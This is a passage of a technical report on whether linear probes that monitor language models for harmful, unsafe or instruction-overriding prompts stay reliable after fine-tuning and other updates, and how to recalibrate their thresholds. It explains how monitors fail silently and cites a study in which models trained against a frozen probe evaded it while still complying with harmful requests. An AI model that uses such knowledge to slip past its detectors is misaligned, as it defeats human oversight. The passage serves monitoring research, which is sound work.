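The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is clear, but the cell counts make the evidence on fine-tuning look larger than it is. The 720 LoRA cells come from only six fine-tuned models, three for each original model. The merged versions reuse the same fine-tunes, and the QLoRA cells come from two models. When Duan repeated one of the fine-tunes with different random seeds, the median changes in AUC differed by at most 0.024, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the drops. Fine-tuning on other data might do more or less damage.

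Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models with XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" Each base model has two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by training the base on 800,000 samples curated with its larger R1 model. Tsatsos applied the base model's probe to both successors and measured how far the "safety direction", the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, had rotated.

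| Base model | AUC on the base | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

On OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts that the probes had not trained on, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

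These averages do not rule out some losses. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the published interval extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow. On the distilled Llama model, with the probe fixed at one layer, the AUC fell by 0.125 on prompts about historical events, but that group has only 50 prompts, so the fall could be due to chance.

Refitting can improve a probe even when its AUC hasn't changed on the new model. Probes that Tsatsos refitted on the successors scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher on XSTest than the frozen ones, and about 0.06 higher on OR-Bench for two of the chat models. The successors separate safe from unsafe prompts better than the base models do, so a frozen probe can miss part of the signal and still match its old score. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found a similar improvement in OLMo-3, an open model family, where refitted probes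 for true and false statements made fewer errors after post-training.

### How a direction can rotate while a fixed boundary still works

A linear probe's score, w·h + b, depends only on the component of the activations h along the weight vector w, so changes in h perpendicular to w don't affect the score.

Suppose a layer has just two activations. In the base model, safe prompts scatter around (0, 0) and unsafe prompts around (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe uses only the first activation. Its separation, the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations, is 2. If the scores follow bell curves, then

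AUC = Φ(separation / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A separation of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92.

Now suppose the successor rotates the safety direction by 30°, so that unsafe prompts scatter around (1.73, 1). The frozen probe doesn't use the second activation, so its separation is 1.73 and its AUC is 0.89. In general, it keeps a share cos θ of the separation after a rotation by θ:

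| Rotation | Separation kept | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.92 |
| 17° | 96% | 0.91 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.88 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

The rotations that Tsatsos measured would therefore lower the AUC of a probe like this one by less than 0.05. The AUC of the real probes fell by less than that, partly because the classes are further apart in the successors. If the separation in the example grows from 2 to 2.3 during the 30° rotation, the frozen probe has a separation of 1.99 and its AUC is 0.92 again.

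The frozen probes also kept 88% to 98% of the available separation on the distilled models, more than the cosines of 0.82 to 0.86 predict. Part of the rotation may lie in directions that the probes don't use. Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory, and it did not hold consistently for the chat models. Distillation rotated the directions for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", by comparable amounts, so the rotation isn't specific to safety.

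A probe can also fail without any rotation. In a variant of the example, the base model's second activation has a standard deviation of 5 and the same average in both classes. Fine-tuning then adds 0.3 times the second activation to the first. The class averages stay the same, so the angle is zero, but the standard deviation of the first activation rises from 1 to 1.8. This lowers the separation to 1.1 and the AUC to 0.78. A refitted probe can subtract 0.3 times the second activation and restore the AUC to 0.92.

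Something like this may have happened in the models Duan tested. Refitting the probe recovered nearly all the lost AUC in the 42 cells where Duan tried it. So did mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, which requires no labels. Duan doesn't identify which directions moved, but suggests that personal data may lie along directions in which activations vary little. A small amount of interference from a more variable feature would do the most harm there.

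The angle between two models' directions is a poor substitute for testing the probe, because it doesn't account for the spread of the scores, which can change the AUC as much as a change in direction does.

### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that the probes detect different things. Duan's overall rates for each type of probe understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of the cells are quantised models, which had only 16 big drops in total. The ranges in the last column below follow from the published counts.

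| What the probe detects | Median AUC before the update | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuned models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | 57% | 82% to 86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 50% to 54% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 28% to 31% |
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 0.99 | 8% | 8% to 12% |

The probes in the bottom row, which Duan calls "refusal-compliance", use the same prompts and labels as Tsatsos. Their median change was only −0.005, so both studies found that frozen probes mostly keep working on this dataset.

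The AUC scale explains some of the difference between the rows. A probe that starts at 0.99 has to lose about 35% of its separation for its AUC to fall by 0.05, whereas one that starts at 0.85 has to lose only 19%. Counting big drops therefore makes the XSTest probes look more robust than they are. But the scale doesn't explain the whole difference, because the median changes correspond to losses of roughly 8% of the separation for XSTest and 31% for personal data.

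The content of the fine-tuning also seems to matter. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to remove personal data from text, which may have altered the features that the personal-data probes use. The probes for harmful requests lost accuracy mainly after fine-tuning on safety behaviour and hardly at all after the privacy fine-tune. However, the safety fine-tunes did little damage to the XSTest probes, so this pattern doesn't always hold. For an override detector, the obvious risk is a fine-tune meant to improve instruction following.

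The figure for personal data may not apply to every privacy probe. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) also examines how quantisation and fine-tuning affect privacy probes, but its probes detect an intent to violate someone's privacy, whereas Duan's detect personal details in a text. *NeuroFilter* finds that the relevant direction differs between contexts, so a single frozen direction could miss violations in a new context even if the model had not changed.

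The size of the update doesn't explain the disagreement, because the frozen probes did better after training on 800,000 samples than after a small LoRA fine-tune, which is a much smaller update. The choice of layer doesn't explain it either. Tsatsos picked the layer that worked best on the training prompts, which could have hidden failures at other layers, but a check of every layer with a simpler classifier found no average loss greater than 0.030.

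The chat template alone can't have caused the drops Duan found, because the prompts were in chat format both before and after the update. Tsatsos left the template out so that base models and successors would receive identical tokens. This limits what the results show, because the chat models ran outside their normal format, and in ordinary use the template's markers would also affect the activations.

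Two other differences could matter, but neither study measured their effects separately. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, which reduces the influence of any one token's quirks, whereas Duan used a single token. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, could also make a probe more robust by making it rely less on small differences between activations. Tsatsos used the default regularisation strength in a standard software library.

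A probe may also transfer well because it partly responds to the prompt's wording, which stays the same when the model changes. Tsatsos tested this by training a classifier on the text alone. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.73, far below the probes' 0.88 to 0.93. On OR-Bench, the classifier scored 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84, with Llama's probe only 0.03 ahead of the classifier. To the extent that a probe depends on wording, good transfer is not evidence that it can track a change in the model.

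The other well-supported explanation is that the probes used different token positions. Duan's probes used the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, immediately before the model responds, while Tsatsos's used the end of the user's request.

### At the position where the model answers

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares probes at different token positions within one experiment. Six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Laubrock trained probes to make the same distinction, both on the tokens of the text and on the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and then tested them on the other version of the model.

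On the tokens of the text, the frozen probes lost at most 0.15 in separation on average. Most probes for the longer texts were so accurate that a loss might not have been visible. A loss would have been visible on short chat messages, but no model lost more than 0.16 there. At the last token, the losses grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the top third of the layers. Losses of that size would lower the AUC of a probe that starts with a separation of 3 from 0.98 to between 0.95 and 0.78. Losses were also substantial, mostly between 0.5 and 1.1, when the models judged whether statements were true or hotel reviews were genuine.

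Refitting doesn't always restore the old accuracy at this position. In four of the six model families, a probe refitted on the post-trained model was less accurate on at least one set of texts than the base model's probe. The largest loss of separation was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on textbook summaries. Duan, by contrast, reports near-complete recovery. Duan's comparison of positions agrees in direction with Laubrock's, though it covers only 12 cells. Probes on the model's response lost 0.082 in AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

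Laubrock also tested which positions carry the change in behaviour. Two of the base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, have public versions from just after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example replies. Laubrock ran the base and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts and swapped their activations at a middle layer. In Apertus, answers about textbook summaries had a separation of 0.43 in the base model and −0.04, about the level of guessing, in the fine-tuned model. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's activations for the text left its separation at 0.43, while giving it those for the question after the text lowered its separation to −0.42, below the fine-tuned model's. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's activations carried part of the change, but from layer 14 of 32 upwards they had no effect.

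From mid-depth upwards, then, frozen probes are most reliable on the tokens that carry the least information about how the model's behaviour has changed. A probe on those tokens can keep identifying the property of the text while the model's answers get worse or better. For example, several base models were poor at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Post-training improved their answers but made the truth little easier to detect, because probes could already tell the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly.

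Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 labelled judgements of authorship. Adding this small set of judgements changed how the model answered, but the probes on the text changed little.

None of these tasks involves overrides, so applying the results to overrides is an inference. It seems reasonable, because an override also depends on how the model uses its input. A detector that reads the instruction's own tokens is likely to keep working after an update, but it may detect only that the prompt contains a conflict. One that reads the last token is closer to the model's decision and needs checking more often.

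### Which stage of post-training moves the readout

Developers usually post-train a model in stages, generally starting with supervised fine-tuning and then training on preferences between replies and by reinforcement learning. A team might build its detector after any of these stages, so it matters which stages change the readout.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on each stage of OLMo-3 to detect whether a model is facing a test. The probe directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final stage were almost identical, with angles under 4° between them (cosines of at least 0.998). The base model's direction differed from them by about 44° in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34° in the 32-billion one, so almost all the rotation in these models happened during supervised fine-tuning. If only the angle mattered, a frozen probe from the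 base model would keep 72% of its separation in the smaller model and 83% in the larger one, but the spread of the scores may have changed too.

Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest change in other work on OLMo models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether OLMo-2 could recall an obligation from its prompt. Supervised fine-tuning reduced failures from 194 to 58 out of 400 and raised the accuracy of refitted probes from 0.79 to 0.95. Later stages barely changed either figure. In Laubrock's experiments, most of the change in the models' answers also occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

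Reinforcement learning may disturb the readout less. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that activations revealed reasoning errors about equally well throughout a run of reinforcement learning, and infers that a probe from the base model should keep working. The finding alone doesn't establish this, because refitted probes in Duan's benchmark were nearly as accurate as before the update even though the frozen ones had failed. A preliminary run by Tsatsos gives the inference some direct support: the AUC of frozen probes changed by at most 0.002 on models updated only with reinforcement learning. But those models' activations had hardly changed, and Tsatsos declines to generalize from the result.

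A model's behaviour can change during reinforcement learning even if probe accuracy doesn't. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that an OLMo-3 model's accuracy on the recall task fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of training on code, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no clear trend.

A detector built after supervised fine-tuning is more likely to keep working through later training stages than one built on the base model. However, the evidence comes from very few model families, and a customer's later fine-tune could move the readout again.

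### What prompt labels cannot show

Almost all of these tests measure whether a probe can still detect a property of the prompt. Tsatsos says that the XSTest label indicates what a well-calibrated model should refuse, and that the study did not measure any model's behaviour. The refusal-compliance probes in Duan's benchmark have the same limitation.

Suppose a model refuses all 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest and answers all 250 safe ones, and a probe separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.99. The probe's AUC for predicting refusals is then also 0.99. Fine-tuning makes the model answer 100 of the unsafe prompts but leaves the probe's scores unchanged. The probe's AUC against the XSTest labels is still 0.99.

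But 100 of the 350 prompts the model now answers are unsafe. If the probe can't tell these from the unsafe prompts the model still refuses, its AUC for predicting refusals falls to (250 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.5) / 350, or 0.85.

### Tests against what the later model did

The most relevant evidence with behaviour labels is about task success. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) wanted to track a model's progress during training without fully testing every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). They sampled several responses from a checkpoint to each problem in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, and recorded the share that were correct. They trained a probe to predict that share from the activations on the prompt, then applied it unchanged to later checkpoints. To calculate the AUC, they counted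 a problem as solved if at least half of the responses were correct.

They describe the test as predicting each later checkpoint's own success, which implies that they labelled new responses from it. These are some of their longest comparisons:

| Model and phase of training | Probe from | Tested on | AUC, frozen | AUC, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, pretraining | step 200,000 | step 1,400,000 | 0.741 | 0.771 |
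| Apertus-8B, pretraining | step 400,000 | step 2,627,000 | 0.743 | 0.786 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct, post-training | checkpoint 100 | checkpoint 400 | 0.742 | 0.729 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think, post-training | checkpoint 200 | checkpoint 1200 | 0.787 | 0.778 |

The frozen probes did almost as well as refitted ones, and slightly better in the two post-training runs. After a model changes, a probe can evidently keep predicting what the model does, not only what a prompt contains.

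However, the probe that transferred so well is a small transformer that takes in activations from every layer, not a linear probe. Linear probes averaged an AUC of only 0.58 on the checkpoint that supplied their training data, so they had little accuracy that could transfer. The AUC of a third design, which adds trained weights to the language model itself, fell from 0.67 at step 200,000 to 0.57 at the end of pretraining. All three used the same labels and checkpoints, so how well a detector transfers depends partly on its design.

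Each comparison also stays within one phase of training, so none covers the step from the base model to a supervised fine-tune, where other studies found the largest change in the readout. A problem that is hard for one checkpoint is probably hard for the next, so a probe could do well by detecting difficulty without tracking any change in the model. A stricter test would score the probe only on pairs of problems whose outcomes had changed.

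Liu and colleagues tested one abrupt change by adding random noise to the weights of the checkpoint from step 800,000. With the stronger noise, the model's average success fell from 50% to 29%. The probe still ranked the problems about as well as before, with its AUC falling only from 0.79 to 0.76, but it greatly overestimated how many the damaged model would solve, predicting an average success of 46%, down from 52%. Similarly, over the long run of Apertus, the AUC held up fairly well, but the mean squared error of the predictions rose from 0.080 to 0.138. Refitting the probe would have reduced the error to 0.109.

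Success at a task is a different behaviour from an override. A model often fails because it lacks the ability, and its activations may indicate a lack of ability more consistently than they indicate whether it will obey an instruction it can follow.

A probe can also become unreliable because developers use its score to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments in which models were fine-tuned to lower the score of a probe for harmful responses. When the probe stayed frozen, the models' activations moved to the harmless side of its boundary, but the models continued to comply with harmful requests. When the researchers updated the probe throughout training, harmful compliance fell. New probes trained on the resulting models detected harmfulness about as well as probes on the original models did. A team that has trained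 a model against its detector therefore needs to refit the detector before relying on it again, even if its scores have improved.

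## Why can the alarm rate change when the ranking does not, and what repairs it?

As the example with seven prompts showed, a shift in every score changes which prompts raise an alarm but does not change the AUC. A frozen probe can therefore rank prompts on a successor model as well as before and still raise far too many or far too few alarms.

### An example with normally distributed scores

Suppose that on the old model, the detector's scores for negatives (prompts that should not raise an alarm) follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for positives follow a bell curve of the same width with a mean of 2.33. The AUC is then 0.95. A team that accepts false alarms on 1% of negatives sets its threshold at 2.33, because 1% of negatives score above that. At this threshold, the detector catches half of the positives.

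If an update adds the same amount to every score, the AUC stays at 0.95, but both alarm rates change:

| Shift in every score (standard deviations) | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 31% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 50% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 69% |
| +1 | 9.2% | 84% |

An update that multiplies every score by 1.2 also preserves their order but raises the false-positive rate to 2.6%.

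The false-positive rate grows by a larger factor when the target is stricter. A shift of half a standard deviation multiplies the rate by 2.5 if the target was 5%, by 3.4 if it was 1% and by 4.8 if it was 0.1%. The 5% target still produces the most extra false alarms.

### What happened in 16 public updates

Shire and Kim trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts on the old version of each model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the new version. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of the tests on a second dataset, for a total of 18 test cells. They call a cell damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubles or falls to half or less.

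The first phase covered six releases that turned a base model into a chat model, and the step from the Llama 3 base model to Llama 3.1. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 cells. The second phase covered four new versions of chat models and five single stages of post-training. There the rate at least doubled in 2 of 9 cells and fell to half or less in 1. These are some of the results:

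| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | True-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to supervised fine-tune | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, chat models | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo-2 7B, supervised fine-tune to preference training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
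| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The alarm rate rose most in the first row, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is an average over many random splits of the prompts, so it differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01.) In the normal example, a rise of that size would take a shift of 1.3 standard deviations. The AUC fell by only 0.0058, its largest change in any cell. The detector also caught twice as many harmful prompts as before, so a team that tracked only detections would have seen an improvement. The reverse happened in the last row, where the detector caught half as many harmful prompts as before and the AUC barely changed.

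The count of ten doublings is imprecise because four of those cells had ratios between 2.1 and 2.4, and some splits of the prompts gave a ratio below 2. At a 5% target, only five cells doubled and the same one halved, as expected if stricter targets magnify a given shift.

The design doesn't support the conclusion that updating a chat model is safer than turning a base model into one, because much else differed between the phases. In the first, both versions received prompts without a chat template, and the probe averaged the activations over all tokens. In the second, chat models received the prompts in their own templates, and the probe averaged over the user's message only. Most first-phase cells also used a different dataset. In the second phase only, Shire and Kim fixed a rule for choosing the updates before they saw any scores.

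The input format matters within the second phase too. Both updates that doubled the alarm rate also changed the model's input. The Llama 3.1 template adds a default system prompt, and the OLMo-2 base model received raw text while its fine-tuned version received text in a template. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes on the last token of the formatted prompt, no update doubled the rate, and the Llama update cut it by at least half. They also chose new layers for this test, so the change of token may not fully explain the difference. Still, a team can't assume that an update will move the rate in the same direction for two detectors that use different tokens.

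A more controlled comparison used LoRA to fine-tune the same base model, Mistral-7B, on different data. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with safety data. Longer training did not make this worse, though each kind of data had only one training run. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful.

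### Estimating the new rate without labels

A team that has kept its harmless prompts can run them through the new model and see how the scores have moved. The estimated-rate check by Shire and Kim needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores, before and after the update. If the scores followed a bell curve, the share above the threshold T would be

estimated rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

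where Φ is, as before, the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The check divides the estimate for the new model by the estimate for the old one and raises a flag if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

For example, suppose the threshold is 2.33 and the mean moves from 0 to 0.5 while the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the mean. The estimated rate is 6.4%, more than six times the old rate, so the check raises a flag.

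Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of a first-phase cell and a layer. They calculated the mean and standard deviation from one set of harmless prompts and measured the real false-positive rate on another:

| Method | Damaged combinations flagged | Others cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated-rate check | 92% | 90% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 97% | 54% |
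| AUC rule | 2% | 100% |

The AUC rule, which they built from Duan's criteria, flags a change if the AUC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between two sets of scores, so it also flags many changes that barely affect the alarm rate.

The estimated-rate check is good, but a threshold that passes it may no longer work. The check cleared about 56 combinations on average, and about 15% of those were damaged. It also did worse on some updates than on others, and for Qwen2.5 it missed more than two thirds of the few damaged layers.

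The mean and standard deviation of the new scores are enough for a useful estimate because most of the change is a shift and a stretch. Shire and Kim registered a prediction about this before scoring the second phase. They shifted and stretched the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then compared the resulting change in the false-positive rate with the real one. The two agreed within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cells, compared with 73% when they adjusted only the mean. Among the 22 cells where the rate had really moved, the two agreed in 17 with both adjustments and in 9 with the mean alone.

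### Re-setting the threshold

The simplest repair keeps the probe and changes only its threshold. The team scores its stored negatives on the new model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. In the normal example, a shift of one standard deviation raises the threshold to 3.33, which restores both the 1% false-positive rate and the 50% true-positive rate.

In the nine first-phase cells, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. For the Mistral update in the table, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the repair. On the second dataset, the detection rate fell from 71% to 63%.

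Those averages also hide the error of a single re-set. With 1,000 negatives and a 1% target, the threshold depends on about ten prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for the number of negatives:

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

Here p is the target false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error at 95% confidence. For a 1% target, the rule gives 1,600 negatives for an error of ±50%, 6,400 for ±25% and 40,000 for ±10%. With only 1,000 negatives, the error is about ±63%, so a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate may produce a rate anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

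Berlin also extends the repair to all thresholds. Each release gets a conversion table that translates raw scores into a scale on which a threshold of 0.5 always gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 0.7 gives 0.01%, and so on. Other software can then keep its thresholds when the detector changes. On a credit-card fraud detector, the false-positive rates were within 2.3% of their targets, which ranged from 10% down to 0.1%. That test used a single detector and did not include an update.

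However many negatives there are, they have to resemble the prompts the detector will run on. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may give a very different alarm rate on real users' prompts. When Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate rose by a factor of 1.2 on ordinary harmless prompts, but by 2.2 on the safe prompts in XSTest that sound dangerous.

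A team can also reset the threshold using unlabelled live traffic, which comes from the right users, by keeping the share of traffic that raises an alarm constant. This works well only if the harmful share of traffic stays the same. When it is 1% both before and after the update, false-positive rates are between 0.98 and 1.09 times the target. Suppose instead that the harmful share rises from 1% to 5% in the normal example. The detector used to flag 1.5% of all prompts, and the team has to raise the threshold to 2.95 to keep that figure. The false-positive rate then falls to 0.16%, and the detector catches only 27% of harmful prompts instead of 50%. In the real cells, the same rise in harmful traffic cut the true-positive rate to between 21% and 32%. This is a serious weakness for overrides, because an update can itself make them rarer or more common.

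Another method recalculates the average and spread of each activation on the new model to put the probe's inputs back on their old scale. This restandardisation worked fairly well when half the prompts were harmful, as in the probe's training data, with false-positive rates of 1.0 to 1.7 times the target. On traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the rates were 5 to 24 times the target, and worse than with no repair in 8 of 9 cells. The normal example suggests why. In a half-harmful set, the average score is midway between the two classes, at 1.16. If nearly all the new prompts are harmless, the method moves the harmless average up to that point, and the false-positive rate rises to about 12%, even if the model hasn't changed.

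### Realigning the activations

Re-setting the threshold can't help a probe that no longer ranks prompts correctly. Duan, who found that fine-tuning often causes such losses, also tested a repair that needs no labels:

1. Run the old and the new model on the same prompts and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a matrix A that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible.
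3. For each later prompt, apply A to the new model's activations and give the result to the old probe.

In the earlier example where an update swapped two activations, A would swap them back, and the probe would again give a score of 5. The method requires the old model, or at least its stored activations on the paired prompts.

Duan tried this on 216 cells, of which 111 had deteriorated enough to need repair. The method repaired all 111, where a probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUC or returned to an AUC above 0.70. That bar is fairly low, but the typical result was much better. Probes for personal data, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, returned to 0.853 to 0.861, about the same as the original 0.855. Control runs with a random rotation or mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the improvement came from the real relation between the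 two models.

Shire and Kim tested how realignment affects the false-positive rate at the old threshold. They tried two kinds of map on 27 updates, nine from each phase (the first-phase nine include the two repeats) and nine LoRA fine-tunes. With ridge regression, which predicts the old activations from the new ones with a penalty on large coefficients, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a Procrustes map, which may only shift and rotate or reflect the activations, the rate missed by that much in 13 cases.

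The two findings are compatible. Duan started with probes that ranked prompts badly and measured the ranking, whereas Shire and Kim's probes still ranked prompts well but had a problem with the alarm rate. A map can be accurate enough to restore the order of the prompts and still distort the scores near the threshold. One reason is that a regression's predictions usually vary less than the values it predicts. If realigned scores in the normal-distribution example varied only 90% as much as the old ones, the AUC would stay the same but the false-positive rate would halve to 0.5%. This shrinkage may explain part of the problem with the ridge maps, although Shire and Kim got mixed results when they tested predictions based on it.

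A team that realigns its probe therefore still has to check the threshold, which it can reset using the realigned scores. It should also check the ranking. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission in which realignment across stages of post-training closed much of the gap between the old probe and a refitted one, but sometimes made the old probe worse.

### Why these repairs do not suffice for overrides

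The tests of these repairs used prompt labels, which don't depend on the model, so every stored negative was still a negative after the update. An override detector's stored negatives are prompts on which the old model followed the instruction, and the new model may not follow it on all of them. None of these tests covered override labels, so what follows is inference.

In the example with 1,000 prompts, the new model overrides the instruction on 40 of the 800 stored negatives, or 5%. Suppose the detector works well on the new model, with the scores of the normal example, so it flags 1% of the prompts where the model follows the instruction and half of those where it overrides it. The detector will then flag about 28 of the 800 stored negatives, or 3.5%. About 20 of those alarms are correct, but the team will conclude that the false-positive rate has more than tripled. The estimated-rate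 check would also indicate a problem, with a ratio of about 2.4.

If the team then re-sets the threshold so that only 1% of the stored negatives reach it, it damages a detector that was working. The harm depends on how many of the stored negatives the new model overrides:

| Stored negatives that the new model overrides | True false-positive rate after the re-set | Overrides caught |
|---|---|---|
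| 0% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 0.8% | 46% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 42% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 34% |
| 5% | 0.07% | 19% |

These figures assume the detector scores the new overrides among the stored negatives the same way it scores other overrides. If they are mostly borderline cases with lower scores, the damage will be smaller. The same problem occurs in outlier detection, where *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that outliers in a supposedly clean reference set often push the false-alarm rate well below its target and reduce the number of outliers detected.

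Checking the detector on the stored negatives can also miss damage. If the update lowers every score in the example by half a standard deviation, the true false-positive rate falls to 0.24% and the detector catches 31% of overrides instead of 50%. But it still flags 1.8% of the stored negatives, because some of them are overrides. That is less than double the old rate, so a team using the usual cut-offs would not act.

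A detector that still predicts the old model's behaviour causes the opposite error. It flags 1% of the 800 stored negatives, which looks right, and half of the 200 prompts where the old model overrode the instruction. The new model follows it on 120 of those 200. If the scores don't otherwise depend on what the new model does, the detector flags about 68 of the 880 prompts that the new model follows, a false-positive rate of 7.7%, and catches about 40 of the new model's 120 overrides, or 34%.

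Realignment tends to produce a detector of this second kind. If the map were perfect, every prompt would get the score it had on the old model, and the repaired probe would predict what the old model would have done. The team wants this for harmfulness, but for overrides, the stale-label formula gives such a probe an AUC of only 0.74 on the new model in this example, even if it had 0.95 on the old one.

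Real maps are less complete than this, because a linear map fitted on many prompts captures mainly the changes that those prompts have in common. If the new model's activations on one unusual prompt move towards an override, the map may preserve that movement, and the probe may still detect it. A change in behaviour that affects most prompts is more dangerous. Suppose an update makes the model give more weight to every instruction, and the probe's score correctly falls by 1 on every prompt. A map fitted on those prompts would add the 1 back, and the detector would keep flagging prompts whose instructions the model now follows.

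An update that changed only the readout could also lower every score by 1, and adding the 1 back would then be the right repair. The scores look the same in both cases, so a team needs to know what the new model did to tell them apart. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission that shows, more generally, that no correction calculated from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update. Its result is for probes that predict a vision-language model's errors, which is a behaviour label.

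*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses probes to judge whether a video model has seen enough to answer a question. On another benchmark, with different videos but the same model, a probe's accuracy was 14% at the old threshold and 87% at a threshold chosen on the new data. The paper explains why two common label-free corrections can't replace choosing a new threshold this way. One estimates the new base rate from the share of cases flagged at the old threshold, but that share is already wrong. The other, temperature scaling, rescales the detector's confidence, which doesn't change its accuracy at a fixed threshold.

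A model update can change how well the distinction a probe detects predicts the model's behaviour. In the OLMo-2 recall task of Laubrock's *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's preferences rose from 0.37 to 0.67 after supervised fine-tuning. An update could also weaken this link, so restoring the old internal distinction does not guarantee that it predicts the new model's behaviour.

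A team can partly solve the problem by resetting the threshold on neutral prompts, which contain no instruction that goes against a habit. These prompts are negatives for every successor because they give the model no such instruction to override, so they need no new labels. They would reveal a large shift in the scores. But they are a different population from conflict items that the model follows, and the Phi update showed that the false-positive rate can double on difficult negatives while barely changing on easy ones. To set the rate for conflict items, a team needs conflict items that it has seen the new model follow.

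## Can one detector serve several models?

There are good reasons to hope that one override detector can serve several models, even though its labels, weights and threshold all depend on how one particular model behaves. A team that runs five models would then avoid the work of building five detectors. Many models share the tendencies that lead to overrides. Their internal geometry may also be similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, which would give a direction in one model a counterpart in another. Some transferred probes also work well. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies attacks that plant text in an AI agent's stored memory, most probes carried over from another model had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained on the model itself.

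The small overlap between different models' failures does not rule out a shared detector. Even a single model fails on largely different questions when the kind of prompt changes. Yet for *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B with one kind of prompt and tested it with another. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a probe trained on the second kind. The activations the probe reads apparently change along with the failures. But these activations all came from one model, so each position in them kept its meaning, and the probe read them after the model had answered.

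To share a detector across models, a team could train a separate probe for each model on one set of generic labels, transfer one probe between models using a map between their activations, or use one detector that reads only text or output probabilities.

### Generic labels with a separate probe for each model

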